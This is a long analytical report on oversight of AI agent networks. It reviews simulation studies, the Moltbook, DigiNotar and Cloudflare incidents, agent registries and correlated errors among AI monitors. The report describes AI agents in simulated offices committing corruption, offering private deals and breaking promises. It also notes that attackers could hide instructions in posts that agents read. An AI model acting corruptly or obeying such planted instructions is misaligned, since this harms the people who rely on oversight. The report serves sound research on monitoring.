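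Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails nearly every time. That conclusion depends on the models included. For GPT-5 Mini and Claude, the average failure rate differs by about 58 percentage points between the best and worst templates, but by only 21 points between the two models. Across all six models, the pattern reverses, with a difference of about 21 points between templates and 57 between models. The choice of model therefore still matters to someone who has to fill an office.

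The researchers explain Qwen3.5-4B's constant failures by saying the model was capable enough to overwhelm the institutions. That explanation is unlikely, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more capable and had the lowest average failure rate.

It is also unclear which features of a structure helped. Claude failed twice as often under the federal template as under the communist one, even though the federal template has the most formal checks and balances. But the templates also differ in their offices, economies and number of agents. More agents may produce longer transcripts, which give the judge more chances to find a violation. The samples are also small, and some confidence intervals overlap. For GPT-5 Mini, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 47% to nearly 100% under the communist template and from 7% to 65% under the socialist one. When the researchers removed the political labels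 from GPT-5 Mini's instructions, the overall pattern was similar, so the labels alone probably do not explain the failures.

### How reliable was the judge?

The researchers had at least three people rate each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing the judge's verdicts, and used the majority rating. The majority considered 82% of the segments the judge flagged to be corrupt, and the judge flagged 74% of the segments the majority considered corrupt. Agreement among the human raters was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

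The researchers describe their rates as mildly conservative because the corrupt segments the judge missed outnumbered the clean ones it flagged. That is reasonable for segments but less certain for whole runs, because a single false flag can turn a clean run into a failure. The study covers 28,112 segments, or about 156 per run if they all came from the 180 runs in the table. But nine of Claude's ten runs under the socialist template had no qualifying flag, so false flags cannot have been common there.

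The judge may also have counted some failures in which an agent described corruption in the simulated country but did not commit it. One of the researchers' examples of a positive case describes fuel smugglers bribing low-level transport officers, and no agent played either role.

The paper also says that simple safeguards, such as a strict charter against bribery, reduced risk in some settings. But its table of tests that switch individual safeguards on and off lists every test as not run, so the claim has little support.

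### Elected managers in a small workplace

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller organisation called the Hierarchical Game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens. An agent that contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything ends with 45.6, so an agent can gain by keeping its tokens and letting the others contribute.

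One agent can serve as manager. The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. It can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each token takes 3 from the target, so spending 5 tokens on a free rider more than cancels the gain from free riding. It has a similar budget for rewards. In the versions with elections, the agents vote every five rounds, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Candidates can send private messages to voters, and the sitting manager can vote for itself.

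The researchers ran twelve experiments with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and they ran each setup two to five times. They report averages but not how much the games varied, which seems to have been a lot. Two of the experiments included the same condition, with no manager and no communication. Gemini contributed something in 96% of cases in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek did so in 64% and 97% respectively. Smaller differences elsewhere in the study could easily be due to chance.

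Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok agents cooperated 16% of the time when they had no manager and could not talk, 95% when they could talk but had no manager, and 100% when they could talk and had a manager who could punish. The manager alone therefore can't be credited with the rise from 16% to 100%. A fairer comparison comes from groups of five different models that could always talk. These groups cooperated 99–100% of the time with an elected manager. Without one, the five combinations that included Qwen cooperated 80.5–90% of the time, and the one without Qwen cooperated 99.5% of the time. So the manager seems to have helped mainly in groups with a persistent free rider.

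### Salaries, private deals and anonymous punishment

Agents offered more private deals when the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered none without the salary, but with it they made 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 offers respectively per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). Qwen's rate rose from 12.0 to 26.0 and Claude's from 20.0 to 23.8, while GPT-4o made no offers in either case.

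Not all of these deals were corrupt. In one example, Claude promises to reward cooperative agents if elected and asks for a vote, which many people would regard as normal campaigning. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell governing from corruption here, and they did not check their classification of private messages against human judgment. The parties also honoured only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. Still, the same models behaved differently once the office came with pay, so a test of an unpaid overseer may reveal little about a paid one.

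The researchers also varied what agents could see of the manager's punishments. In the standard game, everyone saw whom the manager punished and why. In the anonymous version, a punished agent lost tokens without learning who had taken them or why. Agents then broke slightly more of their promises about how much they would contribute. The share of broken promises rose from 0% to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok, while Qwen's stayed at around 21%. These changes are small for a study with so few games. These figures also don't show whether managers punished more unfairly in secret, which matters more for an overseer. The secrecy was incomplete too, because only the manager could punish, so agents could guess who was responsible.

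### Why the first manager stayed

In groups where all the agents shared a model family, the first elected manager was never replaced in 27 elections. In groups of different models, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, each time between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the low turnover to split votes. In a group of five, a manager with two votes beats three challengers with one vote each, even though most agents voted for someone else.

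This result would worry anyone who relied on elections among similar agents to remove a bad overseer, but the evidence is thin. A 20-round game with a vote every five rounds has at most four elections, so the 27 elections may have come from as few as seven games. Even if same-family groups replaced managers at the same rate as mixed groups, and each election were independent, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no change in 27 elections.

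The study also doesn't show that the agents had reason to replace their managers. Most groups with a manager cooperated almost all the time, and it is sensible to keep a manager that produces that result. The researchers could have installed a manager that punished workers at random or kept the rewards for an ally, then checked whether the others voted it out. A runoff between the two leading candidates would have shown how much the split vote mattered.

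### A fixed program or an AI agent in office

The market experiment gives the strongest evidence that an overseer can improve the behaviour of agents it does not control, because it had the most runs per condition and the effect was large in every pairing. But its enforcer was honest and had accurate data. The government and workplace studies give some idea of what can happen when the office-holder is an AI agent that has goals and can send private messages.

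A fixed program treats the same evidence the same way every time. The market's enforcer read only numbers, so a firm could not sway it with flattery, a share of the profits or an instruction hidden in a message. Capture is still possible through the people who write the rule file or through the data the program receives. But there are fewer places to look for it, and an auditor could check the program's decisions by rerunning it on old data.

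The enforcer's drawback is that it cannot handle situations its designers did not foresee. If a box manufacturer's film machine broke down, the manufacturer would sell only boxes for a while, and the enforcer would fine it for specialising. An AI agent could read the manufacturer's explanation and waive the fine. But the same ability would let the agent consider a bribe, and a false explanation might fool it.

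An AI agent may also be a worse detector than a conventional one. In *ReguSim* (2026), a simulation of financial compliance, even the best language-model monitors scored below a conventional detector that had the same evidence and learned from labelled examples.

DeepMind's plan would use both kinds of overseer. Its circuit breakers resemble the fixed enforcer, while the AI judge that releases payments and the AI overseer whose findings can make an agent forfeit its bond would use discretion. The government and workplace studies provide too little evidence to predict how often such an overseer would abuse its position. But models that behaved well under one set of conditions did not always do so under another, which suggests testing the exact model in its intended role, with the pay, secrecy and private channels it would have in practice.

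### How far the simulations are from a deployed network

The largest simulation had 28 agents, the workplace had five and the market had two firms. With only two firms in the market, when the enforcer suspended one, the other had a monopoly until the suspension ended. In a network of thousands of agents, suspending one would affect buyers far less, but the enforcer would find it harder to tell which agents were acting together.

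In all three experiments, the agents had no way to attack the overseer's systems, steal its credentials or register under false names. They also had no human owners who might rewrite their instructions, sue the overseer or leave for another market. Because the experiments were simulations, a wrongful halt could not leave a real hospital without supplies. The experiments therefore cannot show how often an overseer of a deployed network would fail, or whether its benefits would exceed the harm from its mistakes.

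The experiments also do not show whether one overseer is safer than several. The federal template separates powers, but it differs from the other templates in too many other ways to attribute its results to that separation. No experiment compared a single monitor with several independent ones, or measured whether monitors that run on similar models make the same errors.

Researchers could answer some of these questions with small changes to the market experiment. They could keep the firms, products and fines but corrupt the detector's data in some runs, give the Controller's job to a language model in others, and let one firm offer that model a share of its profits.

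## Breached identity authorities: Moltbook, DigiNotar and public certificate logs

Unlike the simulations, a real network faces intruders. An intruder who breaks into the body that vouches for identities can pose as any participant.

A thief who steals the secret key of one box manufacturer in the packaging market can trade in that manufacturer's name until the operator cancels the key. With the registry's signing key, the thief could not only add false sellers but also pose as any existing manufacturer, shop or hospital. A hospital could not prevent this by guarding its own key, because the other agents check only the registry's signature. The theft of the signing key is also harder to repair, because nobody can then rely on any credential that carries the registry's signature, including the genuine ones. When only one manufacturer's key is stolen, the operator can cancel it while everyone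 else keeps trading.

An intruder's powers after a breach depend on what the identity authority holds. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, stored its agents' secret credentials, so anyone who obtained them in a leak could take over existing identities. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, signed credentials for websites, so an intruder in its systems could create new credentials.

### Moltbook's exposed database

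AI agents on Moltbook post, comment and vote while their owners watch. The site attracted wide attention in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had written all of its code.

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported that the site's database lacked proper access controls. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone on the internet could read and change the data without logging in. The database held about 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. An authentication token is a secret string that an agent presents in place of a password. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the token as effectively an agent's proof of identity. Someone who copied the tokens could have posed as any agent on the site.

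The damage could also have spread beyond Moltbook. Some of the private messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which would have let anyone who read them use OpenAI's service at the owner's expense. Because outsiders could edit posts, an attacker could also have hidden instructions in a popular post for thousands of agents to read, without impersonating any of them.

Wiz reported the fault to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC, and the first repair, at 23:29, protected the tokens. Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit posts and read other tables. The last repair came at 01:00 on 1 February, about three hours after the report. Jameson O'Reilly, an independent security researcher, had found the same fault separately. Closing the database would not have cancelled tokens already copied, but VKTR, a technology news site, reports that Moltbook also went offline briefly and replaced every agent's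 key. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but its account does not establish whether anyone else had copied the tokens before the first repair.

These repairs did not address a second weakness in Moltbook's registry. The site did not limit how many agents a person could register or check whether an "agent" was a person using a script. Its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, who had 88 agents each on average. If the packaging market ranked sellers by votes from such a registry, the average owner would have 88 votes.

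Meta has since bought the platform. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported the agreement on 10 March and said Moltbook's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quoted a Meta spokesperson praising the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents. A large company can probably secure a database better than a new site whose founder wrote none of the code. But Meta also develops AI models, so it has an interest in how such a directory treats other companies' agents.

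### How a Dutch company could vouch for Google

When someone visits google.com, the browser has to check that the computer answering belongs to Google. That computer presents a certificate, a short file that links the name google.com to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every browser comes with a list of root authorities it trusts, and these can authorise intermediate authorities to sign certificates too. The browser follows the signatures from the website's certificate up to a root on its list.

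*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) describes each of the hundreds of root authorities as a single point of failure. In 2011, a browser normally accepted a certificate for google.com from any of them, including one Google had never dealt with. Having many authorities therefore gave little protection, because an intruder needed to break into only one.

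DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. It issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security company Fox-IT, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The intruder had reached the protected part of the network that held the certificate servers by 1 July, and made the first false certificate on 10 July.

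DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after staff restored a broken automated test and it found certificates that were not in the company's office records. DigiNotar cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later criticised the company in *Operation Black Tulip* for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

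DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains. In August, an attacker used it to intercept connections between Google and its users. Their browsers normally accepted the attacker's computer as Google, so the attacker could read the traffic or collect passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They call this a very rough guide to the number of people affected, since several users can share an address and one user can have several.

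On 28 August, a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted a warning that his Chrome browser had shown him. Google makes Chrome, so it had been able to build in an extra check for its own certificates. A bank with no browser of its own would not have had this protection, so a false certificate in its name might have lasted longer.

### Why nobody could trust DigiNotar's remaining certificates

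The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, where DigiNotar generally kept its log files, and had tampered with those files. The absence of suspicious entries therefore could not rule out other false certificates.

As a physical safeguard, DigiNotar also kept the private keys for signing certificates in a separate hardware device, and staff had to activate them with smartcards. But the company had almost no records of when staff had done so. Some servers had also been signing lists of cancelled certificates automatically, which meant that their keys were active and the intruder might have used them.

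On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server that browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. Until then, the server had approved any certificate that DigiNotar had not cancelled. Now it approved only those on a list of known genuine certificates, which blocked false ones that nobody had discovered. The server might still have approved some false certificates, because the intruder may have given them the same serial numbers as genuine ones.

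The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. The government did not cancel the DigiNotar certificates for its own services until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some others, with extra security measures, after a general cancellation in November. Lawyers, notaries and ministries relied on these certificates, so cancelling them all at once would have disrupted their work.

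An agent registry could create the same dependence. If every agent needed an entry in one directory to trade, as in DeepMind's plan, the directory's overseer would have to choose after a breach between accepting possible impostors and stopping the whole market.

### Certificate Transparency, step by step

DigiNotar's logs were poor evidence because the intruder controlled them. Certificate Transparency, which all major browsers support, puts a record of each certificate in public logs outside the authority's systems. Treitz and Künnemann describe the usual process:

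1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, its operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate.
4. The browser accepts the certificate only if it has enough timestamps from logs on the browser's list.
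5. Independent monitors download the logs and alert website owners to new certificates in their names.

Chrome, Firefox and Safari require a certificate to have two timestamps, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and they must come from at least two different log operators. If an intruder in DigiNotar's systems issued a false Google certificate today, browsers would reject it without these timestamps, and sending it to honest logs to get them would let Google find it, usually within about a day.

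### A small Merkle tree

The logs must be append-only, meaning operators can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones unnoticed. Each operator therefore arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function to reduce the whole log to a single fingerprint. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two different inputs that produce the same fingerprint.

A toy version can use two-digit numbers and combine two fingerprints, x and y, by taking the last two digits of 3x + 7y. Suppose a log has four certificates, A, B, C and D, with fingerprints 12, 45, 7 and 30.

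- A and B give 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so their combined fingerprint is 51.
- C and D give 3 × 7 + 7 × 30 = 231, so theirs is 31.
- Combining 51 and 31 gives 3 × 51 + 7 × 31 = 370, so the fingerprint of the whole log, called the root, is 70.

The operator signs and publishes the root, 70. If it later replaced B with a certificate whose fingerprint was 46, the root would become 91, and anyone who had kept the signed 70 could prove that the log had changed.

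To show that C is in the log, the operator needs to supply only two numbers, D's 30 and the 51 for A and B. A checker who already has C can calculate the 31 and then the 70. The proof stays short as the log grows, with only about 20 fingerprints needed for a log of a million certificates.

A similar check shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the operator adds E and F, whose fingerprints, 22 and 9, combine to give 29. Combining the old root, 70, with 29 gives 3 × 70 + 7 × 29 = 413, so the new root is 13. A monitor that kept the old root needs only the 29 to confirm that the first four certificates are still there, unchanged.

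### What the logs reveal and what they miss

Certificate Transparency makes abuse visible but does not prevent it. An authority can still sign a false certificate, and an attacker can use it until somebody notices and revokes it. Treitz and Künnemann cite Symantec, a large authority whose improper certificates were discovered through the public logs.

Somebody must also recognise a false entry. A monitor can alert a hospital to a new certificate in its name, but only the hospital knows whether it asked for one. A hospital that neither watched the logs nor hired a monitor might never learn that a false certificate had been issued.

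A dishonest log operator could defeat the system in two ways. It could issue a timestamp for a certificate but never add the certificate to the log, so monitors would not find it. It could also show different versions of the log to different people. Each version could grow consistently over time, so people would discover the deception only by comparing the roots they had received.

Browsers could detect missing certificates by asking the log for proof each time, but the requests would reveal to the log's operator which sites people visit. None of the browsers that Treitz and Künnemann examined does this. Instead, Chrome takes a sample of timestamps from users who have opted in and sends it to a Google-run monitor, which checks that the logs contain the matching certificates.

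Treitz and Künnemann used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically, to test whether each arrangement would identify every party responsible for a false certificate without blaming an innocent one. The basic system does so only if the log is honest. An academic proposal for participants to compare their views of the logs cannot remove that condition. Chrome's checks can remove it, but they give Google another central role.

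### The cost of public logs and the power of browser makers

Certificate authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day. If they issued 20 million and sent each one to two logs, the logs would together receive about 460 entries a second. If each entry were 2 kilobytes, a monitor that read them all would download about 80 gigabytes a day. A few large organisations can handle this, but most website owners would have to rely on someone else's monitor. Agent registries would also need a way to cover such costs, and *Beyond DNS* notes that their survival may depend on viable economic incentives.

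Anyone can run a monitor, but browser makers decide which authorities to trust, which logs to accept and how many timestamps a certificate needs. Treitz and Künnemann found that Chrome and Firefox each trusted seven log operators and Safari eight. Microsoft had published no policy for its Edge browser, so the researchers had to test how it behaved.

This power was useful in 2011, when most browser makers dropped DigiNotar more than a week before the Dutch telecommunications regulator ended its registration on 14 September. But a browser maker could also exclude an honest authority, as gatekeepers in other industries can exclude a rival. The logs would not prevent this. In an agent network, the companies that supply the agents' software could hold similar power if they chose which registries the agents accept by default.

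### Agent Name Service and NANDA

Some companies already run central directories of agents. Microsoft's directory automatically includes agents that customers build with certain Microsoft tools, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*. Such a directory lets a firm look up its agents in one place, but this also makes it a single target for intruders.

The IETF draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a proposal submitted to the main internet standards body, borrows from the web's certificates and public logs. It ties every agent to a domain name. A registration authority checks that the owner controls the domain and provides two certificates. A public certificate authority issues one to identify the server, and a private authority issues the other to identify a particular version of the agent. The registration authority also records each registration and later change in an append-only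 log.

Clients can choose how much to check. At the bronze level, they check only the certificates. At the silver level, they also compare them with records that the domain's owner publishes, and at the gold level they also check the log. An intruder who controlled the private authority could forge an agent's identity certificate, much as the intruder at DigiNotar did for Google. The intruder would still need a server certificate, and a public authority should make its own check before issuing one. The log would help clients at the gold level, but the others would not consult it.

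GoDaddy, which sells domain names, built a registry on this design and says it has run in production since November 2025. The company presents its experience with domain names and certificates as an advantage, and that experience probably does make the registry more reliable. But a customer that also got its domain and server certificate from GoDaddy would depend on one company for all three checks, and a deep enough breach there could defeat them together. GoDaddy and another organisation have proposed regularly publishing fingerprints of the log on a shared public ledger. Everyone could then check the log they see against the same fingerprints, which would make it harder to show different logs to different people.

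A valid certificate also does not prove that an agent is safe. The IETF draft gives the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. A version number in the agent's name helps if the supplier reports the update, but nobody can detect a concealed update from the certificate alone.

NANDA is closer to a federated system. Its small index points to records called AgentFacts, whose signatures let other agents check who an agent is and what it can do. Owners can list their agents directly or point to an outside platform. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes another directory that can operate across several organisations.

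Federation would limit the damage from a breach only if each registry could vouch for its own agents and no others. If each trade association in the packaging market ran a registry under that rule, a breach at the film makers' association would expose the film makers, but hospitals could keep trading with everyone else. If every association could vouch for every agent, the market would have the weakness that the DigiNotar breach exposed, because a thief could impersonate any agent by breaching the least secure association.

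A federated index can also depend on a central service. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes an index that supports logging in through Google, so someone who took over an agent owner's Google account might be able to change the agent's entry. *TessIndex* (2026), which proposes a rival design, argues that NANDA does not fully define how to link an agent to its owner, its payment account and its record of completed work. If that is right, a buyer could verify an agent's signature and still not know whom to ask for a refund.

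### A registry on a blockchain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes registering agents on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain under common rules. An identity registry gives each agent a numbered token linked to a file that describes its services. A reputation registry collects ratings, and a validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. Anyone can register an agent without a registrar's approval.

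This design avoids Moltbook's central store of secrets. Each owner keeps its own key, so a thief would have to steal the keys one by one. But if a thief uses an owner's key to transfer the agent's token, the owner has no registrar to ask for the token back.

Open registration also lets in many empty entries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every registration and rating on three blockchains from the system's launch in January 2026 until 13 May.

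| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

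Ownership was also uneven, even without a registrar. On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts held 58.5% of the agents, although some of these accounts belonged to platforms that register agents for other people. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarises a second study that also found many registrations and little activity.

The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than the others. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts first received money from the same source, but two strangers who used the same currency exchange might share a source without working together. However, the largest groups also gave similar scores to long series of agents and reused the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

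Manipulating a rating is cheap. The registry's own summary uses a simple average, and the only restriction on reviewers is that an agent's owner or operator cannot rate it. If ratings could not exceed 100, the number of top ratings needed to raise an agent's average to a target would be

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up,

where n is the number of existing ratings, m is their average and t is the target. An agent with four ratings that average 85 would need two more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one, at a median cost of about a quarter of a cent on Base. The deployed registry has practically no upper or lower limit on ratings, so a single extreme one can raise or ruin any agent's average.

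They recommend using the median, which an attacker could control only by supplying about half of the ratings. They would also require proof that a reviewer had dealt with the agent, and would limit the influence of accounts funded by the same source. These changes would make manipulation harder, but somebody would have to decide what counts as proof and which accounts belong together.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page describes a version of the standard with a different safeguard, which requires an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. This would stop strangers from ruining an agent's reputation, but a dishonest agent could authorise only friendly reviewers. The registry that Xiong and colleagues studied has no such requirement, so both genuine critics and impostors can leave reviews.

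The blockchain may not remove central power entirely. The documentation for *erc8004 0.4.0*, a programming library for the system, describes the identity registry's program as "upgradeable". Anyone who holds or steals the authority to upgrade it could change the rules for every agent on that registry.

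## One fault in a shared monitor: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

A monitor can fail without being attacked. On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot-detection system cut off access to thousands of websites and services, including the social network X (CyberInsider, 2025). Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. About 20% of all websites use it, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025).

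Like the overseer of an agent network, Cloudflare examines and can stop traffic between parties it does not own. But website owners choose Cloudflare and can leave, which members of a supervised market might not be able to do.

### From a database change to an error page

Cloudflare's bot-management system estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. A machine-learning model gives the request a bot score, and the website's owner decides which scores to block. The model needs a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses to calculate the score. Bots change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

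Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the failure the same day:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database to give them finer control over queries. The change made a second set of tables visible to the program that builds the feature file.
2. That program requested a list of columns without specifying which set of tables it wanted. It now received duplicates and copied them into the file.
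3. The software that carries traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. The enlarged file exceeded the limit.
4. The software had no way to handle this error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only about 120, so its account doesn't fully explain how the file passed the limit of 200. That limit was itself a precaution to stop the software using too much memory.

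Engineers at first suspected a large attack. They were still rolling out the database change, so some of the files were good and others bad, and websites kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's servers, also went down, but the timing turned out to be a coincidence.

### About three hours of failures

Cloudflare's account gives two start times for the trouble, 11:20 and 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, detected errors from about 11:30. At 14:24, Cloudflare's engineers stopped sending out new files, and by 14:30 they had installed an older, working one across the network. Most traffic then recovered, and the last services returned to normal at 17:06. The main failure therefore lasted about three hours, although Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published a month later, gives a figure of two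 hours and ten minutes without explaining the difference.

Several of Cloudflare's other products failed too, because they relied on the same traffic software. One was Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own login page, so many customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage. Cloudflare's security systems also kept some of its engineers from reaching the tools they needed for the repair.

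An agent market could easily have the same problem. If the packaging operator's staff had to pass the monitor's checks before they could switch it off, a faulty monitor would lock them out.

### Fail closed, fail open and fail stale

When a monitor fails, a system fails closed if traffic stops and fails open if traffic passes unchecked. Some parts of Cloudflare's network failed closed and others failed open on the same day.

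Cloudflare's newer traffic software failed closed. The older version, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, in effect treating a missing score as a bad one. Websites that used the scores to block bots also turned away many people, while websites that ignored the scores worked normally.

Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identities before they can open a company's internal applications, refused most new logins. This was inconvenient but probably right, since the alternative was to let people in unchecked. Cloudflare's email filter lost one source of information about senders and detected spam less accurately, but email still got through.

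Cloudflare later concluded that its bot detector should have let website traffic through with a default score. For a news site, a few hours of extra bots would do less harm than losing every reader.

Neither choice is safe for every agent network. If the packaging market failed closed, a monitor crash would stop hospitals from ordering sterile film, and anyone who could cause a crash could halt the market. If the market failed open, a thief could crash the monitor and then send fraudulent payments. The operator could set a different default for each kind of action, so that during a failure a hospital's routine order from a known supplier would pass, but a large payment to a new supplier would wait.

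Cloudflare (2026) now prefers a third option, to "fail stale", which means continuing with the last version of the file that worked. Its bot detector would fail open only if no such version were available. Failing stale suits a monitor well, because yesterday's rules will still catch most of today's attacks, but it is less suitable for a registry, where an old copy would still list an agent that the operator had suspended ten minutes earlier.

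The network's members may also make the choice themselves. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask after the outage, including who approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. In the packaging market, buyers with stalled orders might make deals through outside channels and keep using those channels after the monitor recovered. A market that failed closed too often could therefore end up with less oversight.

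### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Cloudflare's customers depended on machines that Cloudflare ran. One update from CrowdStrike, a security company, made its customers' computers fail together, even though the customers ran those computers themselves.

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update to collect information about possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A rule in the update needed 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. More than 8 million computers began restarting over and over, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported.

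Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike also had a program that checked each update before release, but it could not catch the mistake because it used the same incorrect definition, which listed 21 inputs.

If each trade association in the packaging market ran its own monitor but all of them bought the software from one supplier, oversight would be federated only on paper. A fault in that software could disable every monitor at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed its customers' computers.

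### What staged release can catch

Both companies have since started releasing this kind of update in stages, first to a small group and then to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong.

Cloudflare already released its software this way, starting with its own employees, but its configuration changes could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare valued the speed because it helped against new attacks. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, an urgent change meant to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability caused a second outage. It affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

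In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished its repairs. Most configuration changes now go out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects trouble. Cloudflare expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic. It also created backup staff access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 people. These are the company's own claims, and only another serious fault would fully test them.

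CrowdStrike now releases such updates to one group of customers after another, and customers can choose when and where to install them. That choice partly protects them from the supplier's mistakes, but customers that wait too long go without new defences.

The main drawback of staging is delay. Suppose the packaging operator sent a new detection rule to 1% of agents, waited an hour, sent it to 10%, and waited another hour before sending it to the rest. A rule that crashed the monitor would disrupt only 1% of agents. But if the rule was meant to stop an attack already under way, 90% of agents would have no protection for two hours.

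Staging also works best for faults that show up quickly, such as a crash, which is obvious within minutes. If an update made the monitor slightly worse at detecting collusion, the early group would notice nothing, and the update would go out to everyone.

Some users also have to receive each new version first. For one of its systems, Cloudflare starts with customers on its free service. If the packaging operator started with its smallest sellers, they would bear most of the risk of its mistakes while the large manufacturers waited for a tested version. Choosing the first group at random would be fairer.

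### How often AI models make the same mistake

Monitors built on language models could have a version of CrowdStrike's problem, because two models may share a mistake even when different companies made them. The 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cite for this comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and describes only one of that paper's three datasets.

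In that dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues looked at the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. If models chose among the three wrong answers at random, they would match a third of the time. They matched 60% of the time on average. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

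Some matching is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but that makes it harder to explain why the amount of matching varied between pairs of models. In the larger dataset, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. An operator that bought the two best monitors from different companies might therefore get less variety than it expected.

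Similar models can also wrongly exclude the same people. In their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for the same kind of job. If all 20 firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Much of this agreement may have been justified, since some applicants were unsuitable. But if several agent registries screened sellers with similar models, a seller wrongly rejected by one registry might have trouble getting into the others.

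### Do AI judges favour similar models?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement they would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

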